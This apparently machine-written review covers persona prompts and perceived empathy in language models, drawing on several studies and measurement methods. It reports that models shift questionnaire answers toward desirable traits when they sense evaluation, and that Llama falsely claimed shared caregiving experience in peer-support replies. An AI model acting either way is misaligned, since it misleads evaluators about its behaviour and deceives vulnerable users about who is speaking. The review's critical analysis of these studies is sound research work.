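# Persona prompting of language models and perceived empathy

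## Persona prompts, empathy and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes by predicting which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A persona prompt is an instruction that gives the model an identity, trait, role or life history, for example "You are a retired schoolteacher." Developers use persona prompts in tutoring, games and mental-health support. People also bring their troubles to chatbots, so it matters in practice whether a persona makes the replies more empathic, or makes them seem so to the reader. The answer depends a good deal on what a study counts as empathy and who rates it.

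### Where a persona prompt sits

Most chat products give the model a system prompt, which is text that sets how it should behave and that the user usually does not see. The standard example is "You are a helpful assistant". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) describes the system prompt as a default setting that comes before anything the user types. A persona prompt usually goes in the same place, though users can also type one into the chat. It does not change the trained model. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) defines persona-assigned models as models conditioned by an instruction "at inference time", meaning while they answer rather than during training.

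Suppose a user writes: "My manager tore my report apart in front of the whole team today, and I keep replaying it." That message could reach the model behind any of these system prompts:

- "You are a helpful assistant." There is no persona, and the model answers as the default assistant.
- "You are a woman."
- "You are an extravert: outgoing, talkative and full of energy."
- "You once had a manager who humiliated you in meetings. Speak from that experience."

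The prompts differ in how much they specify about the reply. "You are a woman" gives no hint about what to write, so any change it causes must come from associations between gender and language that the model learned in training. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, describes demographic personas in general as drawing on statistical stereotypes already in the model. The last prompt nearly supplies a sentence of the reply. It also leads the model to make a false shared-experience claim, a statement that it has lived through something like the user's situation.

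Studies that use the same label can use very different instructions. In *Talk, Listen, Connect*, Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate its own empathy for people's stories. They assigned shared experience as a number from 1 to 5 without describing the experience, which is very different from providing an invented life history. Any extra sentence in a prompt may also shift the output a little, regardless of its content, so some researchers add a paraphrase control, a set of reworded neutral prompts that shows how much wording alone changes the output.

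A style instruction differs from a persona prompt because it tells the model how to talk without specifying who is talking. For example, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, told a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth. Evidence that an instruction such as "be warm" works does not show that a persona prompt such as "be a woman" would.

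The word "persona" has a second use, which causes confusion. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, separate role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it describes the user. A system prompt can contain both "You are a nurse" and "The user is a nurse", but the second only gives the model information about its reader. *From Persona to Personalization* sorts personas into demographic ones (a group), character ones (a known real or fictional figure) and individualized ones (a profile built from one user's data). A single system can combine them. A Socrates who tutors one particular student combines all three: an ancient Greek philosopher (demographic), a famous figure (character) and a growing record of that student (individualized). Studies of similarity need both the model's persona and the user's, because an extravert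 persona resembles some users and not others.

### Empathy, warmth and rapport

Psychologists have not agreed on one definition of empathy. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, cite a review of 43 definitions. Most accounts split empathy into two parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels, and affective empathy is sharing those feelings or being moved by them. If a manager criticizes someone in front of other people, a friend with cognitive empathy understands that the audience hurt more than the criticism did, while a friend with affective empathy feels some of that hurt too. Some researchers add the motivation to help as a third part.

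Affective empathy is hard to apply to a language model because it refers to an inner state, and there is no agreed way to check whether a model has it. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) redefines affective and cognitive empathy as behaviour that a user can observe. In its terms, an agent shows "affective understanding" when it recognises the user's emotions, and "cognitive understanding" when it grasps the user's perspective and goals. This is workable, but recognising an emotion would count as cognitive empathy under the older definition. Schmidmaier and colleagues note the same overlap in their own questionnaire. If two studies disagree about affective empathy, the wording of their questions is therefore the first thing to check.

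Warmth is perceived friendliness and good intent, and psychologists usually contrast it with competence. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measures it by having users rate how far they agree that a chatbot is kind, friendly, warm and sociable. A chatbot could get the top score on all four without understanding anything about the user. A breezy reply about tomorrow being a new day is warm, but the person with the awful manager may find it tone-deaf. Rapport is a feeling of connection and ease with a conversation partner, so it describes the whole exchange more than any single reply. Some researchers measure affiliation, the feeling of being similar to, close to and understood by the partner.

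### Self-rated, expressed and perceived empathy

Self-rated model empathy is the easiest to measure. It is the number a model gives when a researcher asks how much empathy it feels for someone. Expressed empathy is the empathy shown in the wording of a reply, which human coders or another model score against a scheme. One scheme, by Ashish Sharma and colleagues, covers emotional reactions, interpretations of what the other person feels, and questions that explore further. Perceived empathy is how far a person judges that a speaker understood and cared about the recipient's feelings. That person may be the recipient or an onlooker who reads the exchange. Onlookers are easier to recruit, but Schmidmaier and colleagues prefer recipients, partly because psychotherapy research suggests that clients' ratings of a therapist's empathy work better than observers' ratings.

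A persona prompt can make these measures diverge, so one can't reliably stand in for another. A model's self-rating is generated text, so the prompt can change it directly. If a researcher tells a model that its empathic concern is 5 out of 5 and then asks how much empathy it feels, a high answer may show only that the model followed the instruction. Roshanaei and colleagues warn against conflating the measurement of empathy with its expression. Self-ratings can also be too flattering. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes evidence that models shift their answers on personality questionnaires towards socially desirable traits, and empathy is a strongly desirable one, once they can infer that they are being evaluated.

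The best tests of whether self-reports predict anything else come from research on personality. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions, followed by tasks on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (going along with others to please them). When the questionnaire and task were in one conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding the bias task (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). However, the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation during the task. When the two parts were in separate conversations, the answers of nine of the 11 models no longer predicted their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues then tried 30 persona descriptions, which made the questionnaire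 answers more stable across conversations but did not restore the link to behaviour in any of the nine models.

Those tasks did not involve comforting anyone, so the result applies to empathy only by analogy. Still, other work supports the same conclusion. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's questionnaire answers revealed whether it had a persona, but its behaviour mostly did not. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the self-reported traits of 500 chatbots with the traits users perceived in them and found only weak correlations.

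Expressed empathy is also an unreliable guide to perceived empathy, and here the evidence is about empathy itself. Suh and colleagues collected 695 conversations in which 109 employees of a technology company talked to chatbots about real tasks and problems, then rated every reply. One participant, overwhelmed by a list of seven productivity tips, got an apology for the overwhelming answer and then three more tips. A coder looking for acknowledgement of feelings would find some in that reply, but the participant rated it poor and called the empathy superficial. Another participant read a dry disclaimer that some examples were simplified as a sign that the chatbot was genuinely trying to understand the request. A third marked a chatbot down for not offering videos, which an observer could not have predicted because the participant had never asked for them.

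Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o score 672 of the conversations, and its scores correlated modestly with the users' own (0.37). It matched the user's exact level on a five-level scale 49% of the time, but always answering "very good" would have matched 47% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, compared with 97% for always answering "good". Because the users' ratings were so bunched at the top, only the correlation is very informative.

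### The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale

For a long time, researchers measured perceived empathy in machines by adapting questionnaires meant for people. Schmidmaier and colleagues developed a new one specifically for technology. They interviewed 18 experts, wrote 100 candidate statements, and used expert ratings and several rounds of testing with participants to cut the list to ten.

The ten statements fall into two factors, groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Emotional Responsiveness has six, among them that the system sympathized with the user, expressed emotions and helped with an emotional situation. Understanding and Trust has four: that the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and that the user trusted it. Users answer each statement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Each factor score is the average of its items,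 and the total is

total = 0.6 × Emotional Responsiveness + 0.4 × Understanding and Trust

which works out as the plain average of all ten answers.

The scale is reliable by the usual standards. Its items are highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1), and 51 people who repeated the ratings 12 weeks later gave very similar scores. In the final test, 100 participants each watched an animation of one system in use. The average scores were 75.5 for an encouraging robot at a board game, 60.6 for a supportive office voice assistant, 33.0 for a game-logging app and 16.3 for an ordinary office application.

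That gap is huge and easy to detect. A robot that consoles its user and an app that records moves differ in almost every respect, whereas two personas on one chatbot may differ by a few phrases, and the validation did not show whether the scale can detect such a small difference. The participants also only imagined being the user. All ten statements are worded positively, which may push scores upwards. The scores were mostly, but not completely, separable from ratings of how humanlike a system seemed. This is a problem for persona research because a persona could conceivably raise the score just by making a chatbot sound more like a person.

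### Why a persona might matter

People respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to desktop computers and applied gender stereotypes to computer voices. Language models give people many more social cues to respond to, and Kadambi and colleagues note that many users attribute intentions or emotions to them. On this view, users should expect some of the same things from a chatbot that seems female as they do from women, perhaps including more sympathy.

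Users do not normally see the system prompt, so a persona can affect them only by changing the wording of the model's replies, unless the interface also displays a name or a picture. If the wording hardly changes, users have little to respond to.

Another reason is similarity-attraction, the tendency to like people who resemble oneself. It predicts that an extraverted user will prefer an extraverted chatbot, and that a user will feel closer to a chatbot that claims to have had the same horrible manager. The study by Roshanaei and colleagues lends this some support. Its human readers felt more empathy for a storyteller who seemed to share their emotional experience or moral values, but no more for one who seemed to match them in age, gender or race. However, this finding concerns readers' empathy for a storyteller. Someone receiving comfort from a machine is in the storyteller's position,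 and might find "I've been there" touching or absurd.

The warmth-competence model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues developed to explain stereotypes, holds that people judge others mainly on whether they mean well and whether they are capable. Kadambi and colleagues apply it to chatbots. A persona that shifts either judgement could affect everything else the user thinks of the reply, including its empathy. It could also raise one judgement and lower the other, if a chattier and friendlier voice came across as less expert.

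### Correlation, Cohen's d and Wasserstein distance

Most of the evidence comes from comparing two sets of ratings, which can agree in one sense and disagree badly in another.

Correlation, written *r*, measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no relation) to 1. If people rate their empathy for three stories 1, 2 and 3, and a model gives the same stories 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the model's ratings are all two points too high. Spearman's version, which Suh and colleagues used for their GPT-4o judge, compares only the rank order.

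Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If replies with a persona average 3.5 and replies without one average 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the test of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, *d* between the empathic and non-empathic systems was 2.12. When the same people rate both versions, some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. If that is 0.5, the same half-point gap gives a *d* of 1, so it helps to know the gap in scale points as well.

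Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions by measuring how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. Suppose people rate three stories 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates each of them 3. The averages are identical, so *d* is 0, but to match the human ratings, one of the model's 3s has to move down a point and another up a point. That is two points of movement over three ratings, or a distance of about 0.67. The measure ignores which rating belongs to which story, so if the model had rated them 4, 3 and 2, the distance would be zero even though the correlation would be −1.

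## Language models asked how much empathy they feel

The easiest way to test a persona prompt requires no users. A researcher asks a model to rate its empathy for someone's story from 1 to 5, with and without a persona, and compares the ratings. Roshanaei and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in a study first released in 2024 and revised in 2025. More than two thousand people had already answered the same question about the same stories, so the model's ratings can be compared with theirs.

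### Stories of the best and worst days

The 756 stories came from 126 undergraduates, who each described the three best and three worst events of their lives in two-minute videos. One student remembers how a girl called Carol turned their whole seventh-grade class against them, until nobody would talk to them and they pretended to be ill to stay at home.

About 2,586 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then read one transcript each, so most stories had three or four readers. The readers rated how much empathy they felt and ticked reasons for it, such as that the storyteller seemed to share their morals. They also gave their gender and rated how closely the story resembled something they had lived through. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire about empathy as a lasting trait, measured their empathic concern (the tendency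 to feel warmth and compassion for people in distress) and perspective taking (the tendency to adopt other people's viewpoints).

GPT-4o read the same transcripts and rated its own empathy. In the persona runs, the prompt also gave it one fact about a particular reader: gender, empathic concern, perspective taking or similarity of experience. For the last three, the prompt defined the term, explained the scale and assigned the model that reader's score. Roshanaei and colleagues tested whether this moved the model's rating closer to that reader's. The goal was to match the reader, so if a reader felt little empathy for the student whom Carol bullied, the model's rating should be low too.

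### Better ranking, wider gap

Without a persona, GPT-4o's self-reported empathy was higher on average than that of human readers and varied less from story to story. It averaged 3.615 with a standard deviation of 0.745, compared with 3.23 and 1.074 for the readers. All four personas slightly widened the gap between the averages.

| Fact about the reader in the prompt | Correlation with readers (*r*) | Average gap (people minus model) | Cohen's *d* | Wasserstein distance |
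|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | −0.386 | −0.337 | 0.386 |
| Gender | 0.232 | −0.462 | −0.401 | 0.462 |
| Empathic concern | about 0.3 | −0.408 | −0.38 | 0.436 |
| Perspective taking | about 0.3 | −0.419 | −0.39 | 0.484 |
| Similarity of experience | 0.346 | −0.480 | −0.458 | 0.541 |

The values of *d* for empathic concern and perspective taking are calculated from the study's average gaps and error sizes. The two correlations marked "about" are looser estimates, based on the assumption that the model's ratings were roughly as spread out as under the other prompts.

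The *d* in this table divides by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which depends on how spread out each set of ratings is and on how well they correlate. With no persona, the calculation is

SD of differences = √(1.074² + 0.745² − 2 × 0.25 × 1.074 × 0.745) = √1.308 ≈ 1.144

*d* = (3.23 − 3.615) / 1.144 ≈ −0.337

The gap is a bit under 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Dividing it by the typical spread of the ratings themselves (about 0.92) would give −0.42.

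The prompt in the last row of the table, which told the model how similar the reader's experience was, gave the highest correlation among prompts with a reported figure, but also the largest gap. Both can happen because correlation doesn't measure whether ratings are too high or too low overall. Suppose four readers rate their empathy 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model without a persona answers 4, 3, 3 and 4. Its average is half a point too high, and its answers are uncorrelated with the readers' (*r* = 0). With a persona, it answers 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation rises to 0.89 because the model now gives its lowest and highest answers for the readers with the lowest and highest ratings, but its average is a full point too high. A researcher who wants to predict which readers a story will move should still prefer the answers with a persona, unlike someone who plans to replace survey respondents with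 simulated ones and report the average.

When two sets of ratings correlate better, the differences between them become less spread out, so the same gap gives a larger *d*. With the similarity prompt, the standard deviation of the differences fell from 1.144 to about 1.045, which would have moved *d* from −0.337 to −0.37 even if the gap had stayed at 0.386. So roughly a quarter of the apparent worsening in *d* comes from the improvement in ranking.

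The Wasserstein distances also reflect the shape of the distributions. The distance is at least as large as the gap between the averages, and equals it when matching the distributions requires moving ratings in only one direction. The two were equal with no persona and with gender, where the model's ratings were too high and would only have to move down. With the similarity prompt, the distance exceeds the gap by 0.06, so some ratings would have to move the other way. The model's ratings were also more bunched together, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 by the same arithmetic.

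The personas raised GPT-4o's average by only 0.02 to 0.09 points. With over two thousand ratings, even the smallest increase is statistically significant, but nobody would notice it in a conversation.

However, the averages can't show how strongly the model responds to a persona, because the prompts gave some personas high scores and others low scores, depending on the reader, and opposite effects may have cancelled out. The gender comparison also pools men and women. Measuring the effect of "your empathic concern is 5" would require holding a story fixed and changing the score from 1 to 5.

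### Fine-tuning and the effect of similarity

Roshanaei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired answers. They used 80 stories with the human ratings. Training on the stories alone barely helped, leaving a gap of 0.318 points. When the training examples also included the readers' gender, trait scores and similarity of experience, the gap fell to 0.008 points.

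The ranking did not improve in the same way. Fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to give lower numbers. Fine-tuning with all the attributes reduced the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss and counts large misses more heavily, from 1.207 to 1.149. But subtracting 0.386 from each of the original model's ratings would have reduced it to 1.144 without any training.

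An even simpler baseline ignores the story and always answers 3.23, the average human rating. Its error would be about 1.074, the standard deviation of the human ratings, and no version of GPT-4o in the study did better on overall empathy. This is partly because different people felt different amounts of empathy for the same story, and a model given no information about the reader can't account for these differences.

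Adding the similarity score to the fine-tuned model's prompt brought its distribution closest to the human one, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.248. A persona helped in this case, but only after training that included the same kind of information.

In the study's other analysis, Roshanaei and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much higher the empathy ratings were when a reader gave a certain reason. The coefficient for "had a similar emotional experience to me" was 0.36 for human readers and 0.07 for GPT-4o without a persona. For a similar personality, it was 0.29 for people and 0.07 for the model, and for similar morals, 0.39 and 0.05. These similarities were linked to considerably higher ratings from people but hardly any increase in the model's. Age was an odd exception, with a coefficient of 0.04 for people and 0.53 for the model, even though the model has no age.

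In the fine-tuned model with the similarity score in its prompt, the coefficients for emotional experience, personality and morals rose to 0.68, 0.53 and 0.43, all higher than in people. The model could have used that score both to tick the similarity boxes and to choose its empathy rating, which would make the two rise together however it interpreted the story. The higher coefficients therefore don't show that it had learned to give weight to common ground.

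People felt more empathy when an event was pleasant (a coefficient of 0.41), but the model showed no such effect. It still gave positive stories higher empathy ratings than people did, with a *d* of −0.22, compared with −0.46 for negative stories. It was worse at ranking positive stories, where its correlation with readers was 0.147, compared with 0.260 for negative stories. Roshanaei and colleagues take the missing effect of pleasantness as a sign that the model fails to empathize with good news, but it seems fairer to say that the model was insensitive to how pleasant the event was.

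### What the ratings can and cannot support

This study measured only how much empathy GPT-4o reported feeling, with and without a persona. The storytellers received no reply from the model, so they could not say whether it seemed to understand them. Experiments with users are needed to test whether people find a chatbot more empathic when it claims a shared past.

The improvement in ranking also has a simple explanation. The similarity prompt gives GPT-4o a score that already predicts readers' ratings, and a rule that predicts higher ratings for higher scores could use it just as well. The fair test of the persona is therefore whether GPT-4o with the score predicts readers' ratings better than the score alone, since otherwise the model has contributed nothing.

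The wording of the prompts is also a problem. The "no persona" prompt opened by describing the model as an AI assistant designed to assess people's empathy. The persona line replaced that opening, so each comparison swapped one role for another. The prompt also contained a sample answer, in which the model reads about someone losing a job and rates its empathy at 4. This example, which the human readers did not see, may have raised the model's ratings. Roshanaei and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single model and a single set of prompts, and that high ratings might reflect a general tendency to give high scores.

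The results for the two parts of empathy are even harder to interpret. GPT-4o's ratings exceeded people's by 0.84 points for affective empathy and 0.92 for cognitive empathy, and Roshanaei and colleagues interpreted the second gap as a lack of real understanding. But people rated several statements about cognitive empathy, including whether they tried to imagine the storyteller's perspective and whether they found it hard to relate, while the model answered one question about how well it understood. The two scores therefore measure different things. Even if they were comparable, it would be strange to infer a lack of understanding from a higher rating.

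Other tests reverse the gap. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) applied standardized psychological tests to several small and large models and found significantly lower affective empathy in the models than in human participants. Whether a language model scores higher or lower than people on affective empathy therefore seems to depend on the questionnaire.

People's ratings of their own empathy also predict little about how empathically they write. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 968 participants completed measures of trait empathy and then had conversations that language models scored for empathic communication. The trait measures explained at most 0.4% of the variation in performance. About 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the models' scores supported this for only 9% of them. Harsh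 scoring might explain that gap, but it would not explain why the people who rated themselves most empathic did no better than the rest.

### When the persona and the storyteller share a group

Psychologists have found that people tend to empathize less with members of other groups than with their own. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, tested whether language models given personas show the same tendency. They varied both the model's persona, such as "You are a white person", and the group of the person telling the story. The groups covered race or ethnicity, 21 nationalities and five religions.

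Hou and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly a storyteller had felt a named emotion, from 0 to 100, rather than asking about the model's own feelings. A white persona might rate the sadness of a Black person who had received dozens of job rejections, and then the sadness of a white person with the same rejections. The study tested four open models on 6,050 such events, changing the identities but not the text of each event. This design is cleaner than matching personas to real readers, because any difference in the ratings must come from the identity labels. The ratings measure something close to cognitive empathy, and Hou and colleagues use them as a proxy, though they do not think that language models can empathize.

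In most cases, the models predicted stronger emotions when the persona and the storyteller belonged to the same group. Hou and colleagues measured this gap in standard deviations of the average predictions across all pairings of identities. With the simplest prompt, the gap for race and ethnicity was 1.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.16 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.66 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.58 for Mistral-7B. To test whether chance could explain the gaps, they shuffled the rows and columns of the table of predictions 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. All four gaps were well outside the range that shuffling produced.

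The models differ more than those numbers suggest, because their standard deviations vary widely. Multiplying each gap by the model's standard deviation gives a rough size in points on the 0–100 scale. The gap is about 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B, about five for Qwen, and less than one for Mistral and the larger Llama. Of the four models, only Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller ones, had a racial gap that anyone would be likely to notice. For religion, the larger Llama's gap was slightly negative in most prompts.

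Stricter persona wordings, which told the model to stay true to the identity, widened the gap in Llama-3.1-8B. But for race and ethnicity, the model also started refusing to answer, so Hou and colleagues had to exclude 43% of the events with one of these wordings and 54% with another.

The differences between groups in Llama-3.1-8B's ratings look a lot like divisions reported in the news. Among the nationality pairings, a Palestinian persona gave its lowest average rating to Israeli storytellers, and a Ukrainian persona also rated Russians low. White personas gave higher ratings than Black ones overall. The model also predicted stronger emotions when the prompt described either party simply as "a person", so assigning the persona to a group could lower the model's estimate of what someone else felt.

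A group persona may not have the same effect on a model's empathy for all users. If a developer gives Llama-3.1-8B a Mexican identity and tests it only on Mexican users, the results may look much better than they would for other users. However, a rating from 0 to 100 doesn't directly measure empathy in a model's replies, since a model could underestimate someone's sadness and still write something kind about it.

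### Gender personas and emotional stereotypes

A female persona may draw on the stereotype that women are more empathic than men. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how models associate gender with emotion. The researchers told each model that it was a man or a woman, described an event and asked for the main emotion it would feel. The 7,586 events came from an international survey in which people recalled situations that had made them feel one of seven emotions. The models, which included GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, are now old.

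Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested five models with male and female personas, using three persona wordings. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times with male personas and 7,042 times with female ones, and "sadness" 6,886 times with male personas and 10,635 times with female ones. The largest Llama 2 model answered "anger" five times as often with a male persona as with a female one. A model could answer "anger" for a man and "sadness" for a woman when the event was a serious argument with a loved one. The researchers compared these patterns with the emotions that men and women in the survey had reported, and concluded that the models were reproducing stereotypes rather than real differences between the sexes.

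Each gender accounted for roughly 106,000 usable answers, so anger made up only about 12% of the male personas' answers and 7% of the female personas'. When a male persona answered "anger", the female persona gave the same answer 53% of the time. Two of the three wordings also included an order to stick closely to the nature or characteristics of the identity, which is close to asking for a stereotype. The model was asked what the persona would feel in that situation, so it does not follow that a female persona would respond with more sympathy to someone else's argument.

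Dai, Ma and Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes*, directly tested the link between gender and empathy. In their first experiment, models with no persona read 12 short descriptions, such as one about someone who feels sad on seeing others cry, and chose whether the main character was more likely a man or a woman. Six models chose "woman" 91% of the time on average, compared with 55% for 626 Chinese and Western adults.

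The comparison somewhat exaggerates this striking difference. In a forced choice, a respondent who thinks "woman" is only slightly more likely can still choose it every time, while a group of people with different leanings will give a mixture of answers. Dai and colleagues ran each model 100 times in each language, which is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people.

Their second experiment varied the model's own gender, with instructions to act as an adult man or woman from China or a Western country. Female personas chose "woman" 91% of the time and male personas 67%. Dai and colleagues conclude that a female identity activates the stereotype more strongly. Set beside the first experiment, though, the result looks different. The models had already chosen "woman" 91% of the time with no persona at all, so the female persona apparently changed little, while the male persona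 moved the answers towards "man". (The two experiments used somewhat different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

It also isn't clear that the male personas had weaker stereotypes. A model told to be a man might answer "man" when asked about an unnamed main character because it matches the character to its persona. Testing descriptions unrelated to empathy, such as someone parking a car, would help separate the two explanations. If male personas chose "man" more often there too, the effect would come from matching the character to the persona. Neither experiment had the model respond to anyone in distress, so a female persona's tendency to label empathic people as women is little evidence of how empathic its own replies would be.

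### Personas that describe the user

In their third experiment, Dai and colleagues kept the model as the default assistant and varied the user's gender. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model ranked 16 university subjects for a student who was male, female or of unstated gender. The models had rated half of the subjects, such as nursing and psychology, as requiring a lot of empathy. In English, the odds of those subjects receiving a higher ranking were 0.29 times as high for a man as for a student of unstated gender. For a woman they were 1.19 times as high, a much smaller shift. In Chinese, the shift was larger for women (2.70) than for men (0.52). So the association between women and empathy affected the advice even though the model had not been assigned a gender.

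The same distinction matters for *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025), whose 315 personas all describe the user rather than the model. The study combined eight cultural regions, four genders and six age groups, any of which could be left out, and paired every combination with the same 300 emotional stories. The user first stated an identity, such as a man under 18 from a Protestant European culture, and then told the story. Since every persona told every story, some of the minors presumably described experiences that only adults have.

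Malik and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on two tasks. One was to name the user's emotion, which they call affective empathy, though it would count as cognitive empathy under the older definition. The models' words matched the emotion the storyteller had reported less than a fifth of the time, but the models were free to choose any word, so "furious" for "anger" would count as a miss. The user's identity shifted the predicted strength of the emotions by a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

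The other task, writing a reply, comes closer to measuring expressed empathy than anything else in this group of studies. An automatic scorer based on the scheme by Ashish Sharma and colleagues graded each reply from 0 to 2 on emotional reactions, interpretation and exploration. When the user claimed only to be from a Confucian culture, the exploration score fell in all four models, by 0.84 points in GPT-4o mini, 0.71 in DeepSeek, 0.61 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemini. The emotional reactions score also fell, by 0.10 to 0.56 points. For users from English-speaking cultures, no exploration score changed by more than 0.16 points.

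A user's gender mattered far less. All four models reacted slightly more emotionally to women than to men, whether or not the prompt also gave an age and a culture, but the difference was at most about 0.11 points. Combining attributes often weakened the effect of each one. In GPT-4o mini, the drop in exploration for Confucian users roughly halved, to 0.43, but in Gemini it grew from 0.23 to 0.42.

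Malik and colleagues also looked at what the replies were about. For Confucian users, the replies of all four models clustered more around the cultural label than around the stories, and "filial" and "piety" were among the most distinctive words in Llama's replies. Such replies might bring up family duty even when the user's story isn't about family.

Some of this happened because the models were following instructions. The prompt asked for a reply "based on my description and identity", so a reply that ignored the culture would have disobeyed it. The effects might be smaller without that request. But the instruction was the same for every user, so it can't explain why the models asked fewer questions when given one culture and hardly changed their replies when given another.

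## What a persona changes in the text a model writes

People who care for a relative with dementia often ask for help in online forums, where other caregivers reply with their own stories. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what language models write when prompted to answer as one of those caregivers. They collected 11,277 posts from Reddit's r/Alzheimers and the Alzheimer's Association's ALZConnected forum, along with about 92,000 comments people had written in reply. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma, a small model for medical text, then each replied to every post. The system prompt described a "compassionate peer" who understands caregiving "from the inside".

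### Fewer memories, more emotion words

Goel and colleagues compared the replies using LIWC, a program that sorts a text's words into categories and calculates the share in each.

| Share of words | Caregivers | Llama | GPT-4o mini | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person singular ("I", "my") | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Focus on the past | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Second person ("you") | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
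| Anxiety | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Sadness | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The caregivers, who had looked after their own parents, used words like "I" and "my" about four times per hundred words, and GPT-4o mini about once per five hundred. With the three models pooled, the difference from the caregivers had a Cohen's *d* of 1.04 for these words and 0.75 for words about the past. The models wrote more about the person they were answering, using "you" twice as often as the caregivers did. They also used far more words for anxiety and sadness, probably because the prompt told them to directly name the emotion of the caregiver they were answering. A measure of empathy that counted emotion words would therefore score the models higher than the caregivers.

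Counting first-person pronouns is a crude way to test whether a model claims to have personal experiences, because the count includes both "I'm so sorry" and "I looked after my mother for six years". So Goel and colleagues also read 1,000 of the human replies and sorted the personal stories in them into seven types.

The most common type, with 257 replies, was about dealing with doctors, insurers and care homes, such as which questions about staffing had turned out to matter when a father moved into memory care. Another 193 were about grief, often for someone who was still alive but no longer the same person. In 182 replies, caregivers gave advice by describing what they had tried, and in 160 they said they had been through something similar. Less often, caregivers admitted to their own guilt or anger so that the poster would feel less ashamed (66), described how they had come to accept their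 limits (58), or warned of dangers they had learned about through bad experiences (47). In one of these warnings, a family had thought that turning off the stove would be enough, but the mother found another way to use it.

The stove story is useful because it shows a precaution that sounds sufficient failing in a real kitchen. When the models replied to posts about danger, they usually only named the risk. GPT-4o mini told one caregiver that her instinct to protect her mother from scams was caring, which is kind but gives her nothing to act on.

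### One prompt, three kinds of peer

Goel and colleagues then read 637 of the models' replies. All three models had the same instructions but carried out the role differently. Llama sometimes claimed shared experience, with lines such as "I've been there too". GPT-4o mini generally did not, and wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings". MedGemma mostly reflected the caregiver's feelings back, for example by writing that she seemed to be carrying a lot.

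Some replies fell in between. "Many caregivers have shared with me" suggests that caregivers have confided in the model, though it doesn't claim that the model has cared for anyone. Goel and colleagues call this borrowed authority. They don't report how often any of these phrases occurred, so Llama's false claims could have appeared in one reply in five or one in fifty.

The prompt partly caused the problem. Its instructions were to sound like a real person who knows caregiving from the inside, but also not to invent scenarios. A model has no inside knowledge of caregiving, so it can't fully follow both. The prompt did allow models to draw on "widely shared caregiving experiences", and GPT-4o mini's phrase "many caregivers" seems like the most sensible way to comply. Llama followed the first instruction at the expense of the second. Explicitly banning claims to have been a caregiver might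 have removed most of the problem, but this was not tested.

Goel and colleagues' study also had no run without the peer persona, so it can't show how much of this behaviour the persona caused. They think the peer prompt may have added some personal narrative, based on a loose comparison with an earlier study of ordinary AI replies to caregivers.

### Comfort and deception in the same sentence

Goel and colleagues describe a "synthetic lived experience paradox", in which the words that may make a reply comforting also mislead the reader about who is speaking. When a caregiver on a forum writes that she felt guilty about choosing memory care but came to see that she hadn't failed, her story is evidence that someone in that position can make peace with the decision. The same sentence from Llama provides no such evidence, but the reader can't tell from the words whether a caregiver or a model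 wrote it.

However, the study establishes only half of the paradox. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that no caregiver rated any of the replies, so the comfort is an assumption. If "I've been there too" doesn't comfort anyone, there is no paradox, and a developer should remove the false statement.

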